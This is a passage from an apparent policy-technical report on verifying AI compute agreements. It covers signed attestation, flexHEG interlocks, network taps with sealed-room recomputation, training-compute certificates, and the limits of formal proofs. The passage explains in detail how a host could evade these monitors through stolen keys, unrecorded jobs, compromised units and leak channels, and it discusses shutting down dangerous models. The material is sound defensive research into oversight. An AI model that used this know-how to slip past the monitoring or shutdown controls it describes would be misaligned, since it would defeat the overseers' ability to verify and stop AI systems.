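The simplest monitor is the accelerator itself, since many accelerators can already sign reports of the code they run. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending such reports to a whole data centre and combining them with access controls and tamper-evident cameras that outsiders could view. It describes the existing technology as a patchwork that lacks the precise standards an agreement would need to cite.

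*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how this could document a training run. Keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a session key signs any code and data loaded later. An auditor can then check the developer's logs against the signatures. To keep the logs private, an approved program could examine them inside a trusted execution environment and sign only its conclusion. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing such records in 2025.

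The parties would need proofs about the hardware isolation, the firmware and the checking program. They would also have to inspect a sample of the chips and keep probes away from the memory buses. A single stolen attestation key would let the host sign a false record of a run.

A more basic problem is that signed records cover only the work the host chose to record. The host could run a forbidden job with ordinary software and never request a signature, so the inspector also has to account for the rest of each accelerator's time. Trust in the chipmaker is another problem for a treaty between the United States and China. If the accelerators come from an American company, a Chinese host may fear that they leak data, and a Chinese inspector in an American data centre may fear that the company helps falsify the reports.

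### The flexHEG proposal

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a separate chip to monitor the accelerator. In this design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), an open-source guarantee processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the accelerator and sits between it and the outside world. The guarantee processor checks what enters and leaves against agreed rules and signs the result. It can also block the accelerator if the parties want enforcement.

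Petrie and Aarne use the term "interlock" for a component that all this traffic must pass through. An interlock lets the inspector treat the accelerator as a black box, but it has to handle the data as fast as it arrives. The table gives their estimates for an H100.

| Where the interlock sits | Data rate (gigabytes per second) | Encryption cost, as a share of the H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
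| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 11% |
| On the links to neighbouring GPUs | 900 | 3% |
| On the connection to the host and wider network | 128 | 0.5% |

They favour the third position and would modify or replace the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the network. Outside companies can make such cards without redesigning the accelerator. However, traffic between the accelerators behind the card does not pass through it. The card could read the accelerators' memory directly, but a skilled attacker might falsify those readings before they reach it.

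The guarantee processor would check arithmetic by recomputing a random sample. Petrie and Aarne would like it to match one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, so it could be far simpler than the chip it watches. To authenticate the guarantee processors, the inspector could scan randomly chosen ones and compare them with the public design. The parties could instead use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Their regular structure may be easier to inspect, and the user can vary the configuration so that an attacker at the factory does not know which parts to alter. A third option is to run three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority's answer.

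Software updates can undo all these checks, because a bad update could make the monitor leak confidential data or produce false reports. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the processor accept an update only if a set number of parties have signed it. A host that wants guaranteed confidentiality would need a veto, but it could then block rules it dislikes. To stop a host from ignoring an approved update, the accelerator could require a new licence every few months and stop running without one.

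The parties would need proofs about the guarantee processor, its firmware, its update rules and its communication with other units. They would also have to inspect the enclosures and check that no wire bypasses the interlock. An attacker who compromised one unit could read any unencrypted weights that passed through it. In the proposed network, each unit encrypts its outgoing data with a single key that it shares with every recipient, so the attacker could also read or forge messages from every unit that sends data to the compromised one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each sender occasionally sign its messages with its private key to expose forgeries.

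### Certifying that a training run stayed below a limit

Suppose a treaty limits each model to 10^26 training operations. Ordinary bookkeeping is easy to cheat. A developer could claim that 80 per cent of its accelerators serve customers while all of them train one model, or describe the stages of one large run as separate projects. The flexHEG design instead attaches a record of past computation to the data itself:

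1. The operator switches every accelerator off long enough to clear its memory.
2. Each interlock gives itself a new identification number and sets its count to 0.
3. Whenever an accelerator sends data, its interlock attaches a log of all the computation that could have influenced that data.
4. The receiving interlock merges the log with its own. For each accelerator listed, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

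The log lists each accelerator separately to avoid double counting. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A computes | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| B receives A's result and computes | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

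The total is 3,000, which is correct. With a single running total, A would have added B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and reached 5,000. For a million accelerators, the log would take about 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes accelerators typically exchange, though it could slow a system that sends many short messages.

When training ends, an interlock adds up the entries in the log attached to the finished weights. If the total is below 10^26, the interlock signs a statement saying so and need not reveal the exact total.

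A developer could still try to disguise earlier results as ordinary training data, so the interlock logs a hash of all outside data. An auditor can later confirm that people produced the data, or the rules can require proof that it existed months earlier. With a three-month delay, a developer who split a run of 10^27 operations into ten legal runs would have to wait nine times, a total of more than two years.

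The design also assumes that each interlock can measure how much work its own accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne suggest measuring this from performance counters, the accelerator's instructions or its power use. Recomputing a sample can confirm that declared operations took place, but not that the accelerator did nothing else. A suspicious inspector could assume that every accelerator ran at full speed all the time. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. An honest developer's run that uses 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of the chip's top 16-bit speed does about a fifth of that. The certificate would overstate the run's work fivefold, so the developer could do only a fifth of the work the law allows.

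The log can also miss work that affects a model without sending it data. If accelerators generate a thousand practice answers and pass on only the best ten, the operations spent on the rejected answers may not count.

A compromised interlock could omit its own work or delete entries from data that passes through it. Entries that reach the finished weights by another route would survive. But if the compromised unit signs the final statement, it can report any total, so the inspector should have several units sign for the same weights.

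Cankaya considers such a total too coarse for many rules a treaty might contain. It would not show, for instance, whether someone used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. His own design is meant to capture evidence of every computation a model performs.

### Network taps and later recomputation

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya proposes putting a guarded boundary around a group of perhaps a few hundred accelerators and tapping every link that crosses it. In a data centre that serves a trained model, prompts and answers cross this boundary, while most of the much heavier traffic between accelerators stays inside.

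The inspector's tap is built from fixed circuits and runs no software. It computes hashes of the traffic without interpreting it and sends out only those hashes. The host forwards them through its own equipment, which converts the light in the fibre into an electrical signal and back, removing anything hidden in the fine structure of the light. The host can also send the hashes in batches to hide their timing. An optical splitter returns a copy of the hashes to the tap so that it can confirm the host changed nothing. The host recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the tap sent anything extra.

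The host stores the traffic, and the inspector stores the hashes. Months later, the inspector can pick hashes at random and demand the matching data. The host cannot substitute less incriminating data, because finding other data with the same hash is computationally infeasible.

The data goes to a sealed room in the host's facility, which holds at least three computers from separate supply chains. The host, the inspector and a third party each trust a different one. Each computer repeats the original computation, compares the result with the recorded one and checks whether the computation broke a rule. A verdict leaves the room only if the computers agree. Harack and colleagues propose something similar on a larger scale, with narrow-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre that all parties have verified.

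Rerunning a large model requires accelerators that neither side fully trusts. Cankaya would have a small, trusted device control each one. The device gives the accelerator the inputs but withholds the host's recorded output. The accelerator cannot fake a match with an output it has not received, so the only security-critical step is comparing the two outputs, which is simple enough to verify.

The comparison works best if the rerun gives exactly the same numbers, but an accelerator can round differently when it adds numbers in a different order. If the parties tolerate such differences, a cheater could hide data in them. Cankaya argues that the host can make exact replay possible by recording the hardware type, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests it processed together. He has demonstrated this with an emulator for a model with 4 billion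 parameters, far smaller than a frontier model.

As with chip inspection, about 3,000 random checks would probably expose a host that had falsified 0.1 per cent of its records. The risk of exposure deters a host that wants to keep its cheating secret, but less so if the host can blame a mismatch on a faulty chip. Cankaya leaves open how the parties would tell an accident from a violation.

| | Claims signed by the accelerator | flexHEG | Network taps and recomputation |
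|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Code, data and settings of the recorded session | Traffic to and from the accelerator; parts of its memory | Traffic to and from a group of accelerators |
| Output | Signed record or conclusion | Signed conclusion; optionally a block on the accelerator | Hashes, then a verdict on sampled work |
| What both parties must trust | The chipmaker and its keys | The guarantee processor and enclosure | Optical parts and the guarding of the site |
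| Needs proof | Isolation, firmware, checking program | Guarantee processor, update rules, counting method | Hashing circuits, comparison devices |
| Needs physical inspection | Sampled chips, memory buses | Sampled chips, enclosures, wiring | Splitters, data diodes, cables, the sealed room |
| What one compromised unit exposes | A key that can sign false records | Weights passing through it; messages from its partners; possibly a false certificate | About one bit each time it forces a disagreement |

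The last entry assumes that the physical barriers hold. The inspector's computer in the sealed room handles unencrypted weights and customer data, so an unnoticed radio or power-line leak could expose far more than one bit. Cankaya would tolerate a slow hidden channel out of the host's ordinary servers because it could carry little useful work. However, he says even a few bits leaked from the sealed room could matter.

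### Readiness and cost

| Estimate by | What it covers | Time or readiness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and Aarne | flexHEG, if easy to integrate with current hardware | 2–4 years | $10–100 million for development |
| Petrie and Aarne | flexHEG built into new accelerators | 3.7–7.9 years until these replace older ones at the frontier | Not given |
| Ansari | Operation counters on the chip; claims verified by flexHEG | "Requires R&D"; for counters, 1.5–4 years of development and 4 of deployment | Not given |
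| Harack and colleagues | Rules on computation in data centres | Not verifiable in 2025; verifiable after five years of serious effort | Not given |
| Cankaya | Network taps and recomputation | Aims for deployment in weeks or months | Aims for under 10%, ideally under 1%, of the monitored hardware's cost |

These are expert judgements rather than project records, and Cankaya's figures are requirements that his design has yet to meet. The estimates for new silicon still agree fairly well. Ansari's two stages, which he takes from an earlier study, total 5.5 to 8 years, close to the top of Petrie and Aarne's range. Much of the delay comes from waiting for older accelerators to become obsolete. If a chipmaker started in January 2027, it would finish between late 2030 and late 2034 by Petrie and Aarne's figures. They had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that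 companies plan to build this decade.

Development would cost little compared with those data centres. The separate projects that Petrie and Aarne describe add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, including 10 to 40 for the guarantee processor. This total excludes combining the parts and any research on sophisticated rules beyond their minimum estimate.

Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware and finds that the ones most useful for treaties are the least mature. Inspectors can already visit data centres and estimate their power consumption. The H100 has counters that track operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari considers these counters suitable for cooperative companies but would use an enclosed guarantee processor for international verification. He does not rate network taps as a separate mechanism.

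Working prototypes exist for some of the parts:

- A flexHEG prototype monitors an accelerator from outside through detailed power measurements, according to Petrie and Aarne. It does not sit on the data path.
- Researchers at Rice University built NetWarden, a network switch that removes hidden messages from the headers and timing of packets. Cankaya wants the same function in fixed circuits, which nobody has yet built.
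- TrustGuard, from Princeton, checks a processor's work before letting its output leave. The FPGA version of the checker took only 3,543 lines of hardware description, few enough to make formal verification realistic.
- The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing ways to fill a machine's memory with random data, which would show that it has no room for a hidden job.

None of these prototypes is a complete monitor, and Cankaya lists basic open questions, including how to install the devices securely and power them. It is also uncertain whether passive splitters work on the fastest links in a data centre, which inspectors may have to tap to monitor training.

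Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room. They let the host prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the weights. Cankaya cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. The same GPU can process the tokens in less than a second. Since inspectors need only samples, the proofs may still be practical, as one GPU could produce 1,000 of them in about nine days. But the proofs use whole-number arithmetic and do not reproduce an accelerator's rounding exactly.

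### Do the parties need a chip they both trust?

Cankaya urges researchers to give low priority to developing processors that two rival states can both trust. He argues that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build mutually trusted electronics and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Hidden flaws are hard to rule out because, for example, someone can create one by changing a chip's dopants. Even a simple network tap needs a complicated signal processor to turn light into bits. In his design, each side supplies chips that it trusts, and the two sides jointly inspect only glass fibres, splitters and other parts that contain no logic.

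This greatly reduces what the parties have to agree on, but it shifts much of the burden to other requirements. Each side still needs at least one processor that the other cannot subvert. The three computers must not share a flaw, which is hard to ensure when so few companies make advanced chips. Someone has to guard the boundary around the accelerators for as long as the treaty lasts. The host must also store its secret traffic, or be able to regenerate it, in case an inspector asks for it.

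A guarantee processor avoids some of this, because it can check data on the spot and then discard it. It is also much easier for both parties to trust than an accelerator, because it can be small, slow and open. The approaches are less opposed than Cankaya's advice suggests, because Petrie and Aarne's option of using three processors from different manufacturers is itself a redundant cross-check. Baker and colleagues would use on-chip features, network taps and separate sensors as independent layers, and add whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work. The last three can also help find secret data centres, which monitors in declared data centres cannot reveal.

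Redundant cross-checks look like the better near-term option for checking past conduct, because they can use existing accelerators and do not depend on a chip that both sides trust. If such a chip becomes available later, the parties can add it.

Enforcement is harder to build from devices that only one side trusts. If an accelerator runs only while the host's device and the inspector's device both approve, the inspector can shut down the host's data centre at any time. If approval from either device is enough, the host can ignore the inspector. A third party's device could break the tie, but both states would then have to trust that device.

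## What a proof leaves open

Rival states could each check a machine-checked proof about a shared monitoring device on their own computers. Whatever the device, the proof establishes a statement of this form:

if the assumptions hold, then the modelled system has the specified property.

To conclude that a particular machine keeps data secret, an evaluator needs more than the proof. The evaluator also needs evidence that the proof's assumptions hold for that machine, that the machine behaves like the model, and that the proven property is the one that matters.

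Engineers can prove some of the assumptions a proof rests on. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *The Great Security Update*, Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services explains that a proof about a program typically assumes that the processor works correctly. A second proof can cover the processor, but it relies on assumptions about physics, which nobody can prove mathematically. Cook concludes that proof can raise assurance but never bring it to 100 per cent.

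Engineers can also assume less about outside components. Cook describes modelling such a component, for example an operating system, as if it might return anything. The proof then holds even if the component is faulty or hostile. For an accelerator, engineers could let the driver return any bytes and try to prove that the weights stay secret whatever it returns. But the proof covers only behaviour that the formal model can express. If that model has no clock, the proof does not cover a driver that returns the right bytes late.

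Assumptions can also be too strong. If two of them contradict each other, no system satisfies both, and a tool can then prove any property. Engineers can catch this by checking that the tool can find at least one run that satisfies every assumption.

### Five gaps between the proof and the machine

| Gap | Example | Test: more proof can help if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| The specification omits something that matters | EUCLEAK, where the chip's formal model probably left out timing | Can someone state the missing requirement precisely? |
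| The model omits a physical effect | Hertzbleed, where the clock frequency depended on the data | Has someone measured the effect and found a reliable limit for it? |
| A trusted component is wrong | Fabricked, where AMD's routing hardware applied its rules in the wrong order | Does the component have a specification and a design that verifiers can read? |
| The installed system differs from the verified one | TEE.fail, where an unprotected virtual machine passed as a protected one | Can a verified part of the machine detect the difference? |
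| An authorised person misuses the system | An administrator who edits the key server's rules to obtain the weights | Can a precise rule separate the misuse from legitimate use? |

Cook illustrates the problem with specifications by imagining a completely reliable tool that answers any question about a program. Someone could ask it 5,000 questions, like every answer, and never think of the 5,001st, which would have revealed a problem. Proof can settle any precisely stated question, but it cannot show that the list of questions is complete.

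Even a well-known proof can depend on a trusted component that is wrong. Kathleen Fisher, interviewed with Cook, recalls that the original version of the CompCert compiler relied on an incorrect assumption about its parser, the part that reads the source code. The developers fixed this in a later version. Verifying a component usually closes such a gap, but the new proof has its own assumptions that must be trusted.

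A proof can rule out some differences between the installed system and the verified one. For example, engineers can prove that a chip's boot code rejects any firmware without a valid signature. But the boot code cannot detect a probe on the memory bus or a swapped cell in the chip's circuit, so evaluators must physically inspect the hardware for those.

Rules can prevent some misuse by authorised people. Engineers could prove that the key server never releases a key without two approvals, but not that the two approvers are honest or that nobody has deceived them. The online discussion *proveably safe self driving cars* acknowledges that provably safe code does not prevent social engineering, in which attackers trick people into helping them. It argues that the narrower goal of removing technical flaws is still worthwhile.

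### The argument for provably secure hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the much larger claim that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems more capable than people. In their plan, a GPU would run only programs that carry a machine-checkable proof that they obey agreed rules. DNA synthesis machines, drones and chip factories would have similar controls. The argument has five premises, some much stronger than others.

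**Even a very capable AI cannot prove a false theorem.** This is the strongest premise. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose proof checker is only 300 lines of Python. People can review a program that short, but they still have to trust the computer that runs it.

**AI will find the proofs that people cannot.** In 2023 the best evidence was a system from Meta that had proved 82.6 per cent of Metamath's theorems. The AI-written proof of Signal's cryptography is much stronger evidence. In a detailed 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson accepted that AI would help with proving, but argued that modelling the world and writing specifications are harder and that AI had shown little sign of solving those problems.

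**Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it.** Gödel's completeness theorem implies that a property that can't be proved from a set of axioms fails in at least one system that satisfies them. If the axioms describe a finite digital circuit exactly, that system is the circuit itself, so some sequence of steps violates the property. But a design without a known proof may still be secure, because a proof can exist before anyone finds it. For a physical chip, the axioms are only an approximation, so the failure they permit might never occur.

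**Hardware can enforce the rules.** Engineers could probably prove that a circuit never starts a program until a checker has accepted the program's proof. The circuit would also have to withstand an attacker who heats it, drills into it or disturbs its power supply.

The weakest premise is that **engineers can model physical systems precisely enough**. Tegmark and Omohundro's own list of open problems includes proving that a device would detect every physically possible attack, building sensors whose readings are provably valid, and setting limits on the error in treating a physical device as a computation. They also suggest a GPU that works only when its GPS module reports a permitted location. Engineers could prove that the chip stops when the module reports a forbidden location, but an attacker who can imitate GPS signals could make the module report a permitted one.

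### Dickson's objections

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while people want guarantees about the physical world. His example is the computer that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out errors in its design, but the tool did not show that the computer's transistors were free of defects or that the landing would succeed. By figures he cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. Even if proof had removed all of that risk, about 40 per cent of missions would still have failed.

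Much of his critique concerns biology and society. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, for example, engineers would need a model of the human body, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. This objection is weaker for chips, because engineers design them so that their voltages fall into clear 0s and 1s and can avoid designs that are hard to model, whereas they can't redesign the human body to make it easier to verify.

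His objection about identity applies fully to chips. He asks how anyone, even with a valid proof, would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. He concludes that guarantees about deployed systems would require intensive and continuous physical inspection. He goes too far when he says that someone who uses an AI system over the internet has no way to check that a proof matches it. Remote attestation gives some evidence of a match, as long as the signing keys are safe and nobody has altered the hardware.

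The best field evidence on this dispute comes from a military helicopter. Fisher led a project at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that ran from 2011 to 2016. Before the team changed the helicopter's software, professional attackers broke into its computers with about six weeks' knowledge of the system. The team then used the seL4 kernel to separate the camera software from the flight controls, and proved that every message from the ground to the mission computer had to be authenticated and encrypted. While two test pilots flew the helicopter, the attackers could run any code they liked in the camera's partition. They repeatedly crashed the camera software, but the system restarted it each time, and the pilots noticed no difference from the ordinary version.

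The test supports using proof to defend against software attacks, but it does not show that the helicopter was safe in general. Fisher notes that someone could still attack its hardware or throw a rock at its rotors. The result also depended on an earlier judgement that losing the camera did not matter for security, although on a reconnaissance flight that loss could have ended the mission.

### Can engineers put limits on physical attacks?

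Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but not with his conclusion. He thought engineers could model the physical attack surfaces too. Chip designers already model chips in layers, with the digital circuit on top of the physical layout and the layout on top of a description of its electrical behaviour. An attacker who can disturb a lower layer can break a proof about a higher one.

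He uses Rowhammer as an example. Engineers would model the electrical behaviour of a memory chip, work out every access pattern that flips bits, and rewrite programs so they never produce those patterns. An attacker would not rewrite their own program, so the hardware would also have to refuse any code that had not gone through this process.

For this to work, engineers have to turn each physical effect into a number that a proof can use.

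| Quantity | How to measure it | What could break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to a device that answers a challenge | Time the reply | Someone has copied the key to a nearer device |
| Data leaving through a link | Test the rate limiter at full load | A second connection |
| Row activations before a memory bit flips | Test a sample of chips at different temperatures | A new access pattern |
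| Voltage at which the logic fails | Vary the voltage on a sample of chips | A glitch too short for the sensor |
| Information in one power measurement | Compare the signal with the noise | A better probe |

The limit on distance is the most secure, because it follows from the speed of light. The others depend on tests. If a laboratory tests 3,000 randomly chosen memory chips and no bit flips within 10,000 activations, it can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent of the chips would fail the same test. The chips could still fail a test that nobody has thought of. GPUThor, for example, caused thousands of times as many bit flips as GPUHammer had on the same type of card, mostly by using better access patterns.

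Engineers can also limit leakage without eliminating it. If a power measurement contains a signal S and random noise N, both expressed as variances, and the noise follows a normal distribution, Shannon's formula gives the most information that one measurement can carry:

½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits

Suppose the signal's standard deviation is 1 per cent of the noise's. S/N is then 0.0001, and each measurement carries at most 0.000072 bits. An attacker would need at least 3.5 million measurements to learn a 256-bit key. If a circuit provably replaced the key after a million uses, and each use gave the attacker one measurement, the attacker could learn at most about 72 bits of each key.

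A probe that picked up ten times as much signal with the same noise would reduce the minimum to about 36,000 measurements, and the circuit would replace the key far too late. The proof would still be valid, but the number in its assumptions would be wrong. Engineers therefore need a margin for better equipment, but they have no reliable way to choose one against a state whose equipment is secret.

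An unknown channel is a greater problem. If engineers have measured limits B1 to Bn for the channels they know, the most they can say is:

total leak ≤ B1 + B2 + … + Bn + U

U is the total leak through channels nobody has considered. Measuring the known channels more accurately does not reduce it, and no test gives its value. Until 2025, for example, the delays that GateBleed exploits would have been part of U. The claim "this chip leaks at most 72 bits" therefore has to become "this chip leaks at most 72 bits through the listed channels".

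Operators can reduce U by placing limits at the boundary of the room. A shield that weakens radio emissions works regardless of which circuit produces them, and a rate limiter on the only outgoing cable works regardless of how an attacker encodes the data. The operator still has to know every way data can leave the room.

Omohundro is right that engineers can include physical attacks in a proof, but as Dickson points out, this does not produce an unconditional guarantee. Omohundro largely concedes this, writing that physical failures cannot be prevented in general and that engineers should instead bound their probability and limit the damage.

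### A secure computer can run an unsafe model

Suppose a chip is proven to keep a model's weights secret, compute exactly what its program specifies and sign accurate reports. If someone loads a model that helps people make weapons, the chip will run it correctly and protect it from theft. The proof would still be valid, because it concerns who can read or change the computation, and the harm comes from what the model's answers enable people to do.

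Proving that an AI model is safe requires a much larger description of the world than proving that a chip is secure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The mathematical model for a secure chip covers a circuit and its attackers, but for an AI that gives advice on biology it would have to cover organisms and people. The approach allows a limit on the probability of harm in place of certainty, so Dickson's criticism of absolute guarantees applies less to it than to Tegmark and Omohundro's work. In his 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark used "provable" to mean that the laws of physics make the harm impossible.

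The model itself is also hard to analyse. One method gives each input a range and calculates the range of possible outputs. A critic told Omohundro that in a language model with 405 billion parameters, such ranges would grow until they were useless. Omohundro agreed that this can happen with complex functions and gave the example of x − x, where x lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a basic calculation treats the two x's as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1.

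Omohundro's answer was to leave the large model unverified and have it write a simpler program for each dangerous task, together with a proof that the program is safe. In their paper, Tegmark and Omohundro likewise expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks. The critic thought this would make the systems far less competitive. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes a similar objection to replacing generally capable AI with verified tools. It supports using AI to develop verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

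Secure hardware can still help control a model that nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a GPU that needs a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens to run. Engineers could try to prove that the chip stops within a fixed time after the last token expires, without describing the model's goals. The operator could then shut down a dangerous model by withholding tokens, but could not undo harm it had already done or stop a copy on other hardware.

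Secure hardware also keeps safety tests relevant. If an attacker can change the weights while a model runs, as Eclypsium demonstrated, tests of the original model are weak evidence of how the altered one will behave.

### What an update does to a proof

A proof covers one exact version of a system. After an update, it still holds for the old version, but it is no longer evidence about what the machine runs. Even a one-line fix can add a delay that depends on a secret.

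To verify the new version, engineers have to:

1. Identify every change to the code, compiler, circuit and settings.
2. Check that the old assumptions still hold. If the earlier proof assumed no interrupts, for example, the new code must not enable them.
3. Run the proof software again and repair any steps that fail.
4. Review changes to the specification, which a proof checker cannot judge.
5. Approve the new version for use and withdraw approval from the old one.

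Tegmark and Omohundro point out that a computer needs to check each program's proof only once and can then store the result, so running verified code takes little extra computation. The computer has to discard the stored result if the rules or the model of the hardware change, even if the program does not. Tegmark and Omohundro propose governing changes to the rules with a further set of provable rules, such as a voting procedure.

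The time needed depends on what breaks. Parfait's longest automatic check took about four days, but people may need much longer to repair a failed proof. An urgent security patch may have to go out before they finish.

Dividing a system into parts with fixed interfaces reduces the work of redoing proofs after a change. Cook describes the program that decides whether to allow each request to Amazon's cloud. The program runs more than a billion times a second, and Amazon proved that it follows a formal definition of the company's access rules. A tool that helps customers check their own rules uses the same definition. Amazon can rewrite the program and repeat only that proof, but changing the definition requires checking both the program and the tool.

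Proofs last longest when they hold for any software running above the verified part. The helicopter's separation did not depend on what ran in the camera partition, so the attackers could replace that code without invalidating the proof. With a small verified kernel or guarantee processor in an AI server, researchers could likewise change their training code every day without affecting the proof.

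Even an unchanged system can lose its guarantee. If someone discovers a faster way to flip memory bits, the firmware still has the same hash and the proof still passes the checker, but one of the proof's assumptions is now false. The operator therefore has to review the assumptions after every update and every relevant new attack.
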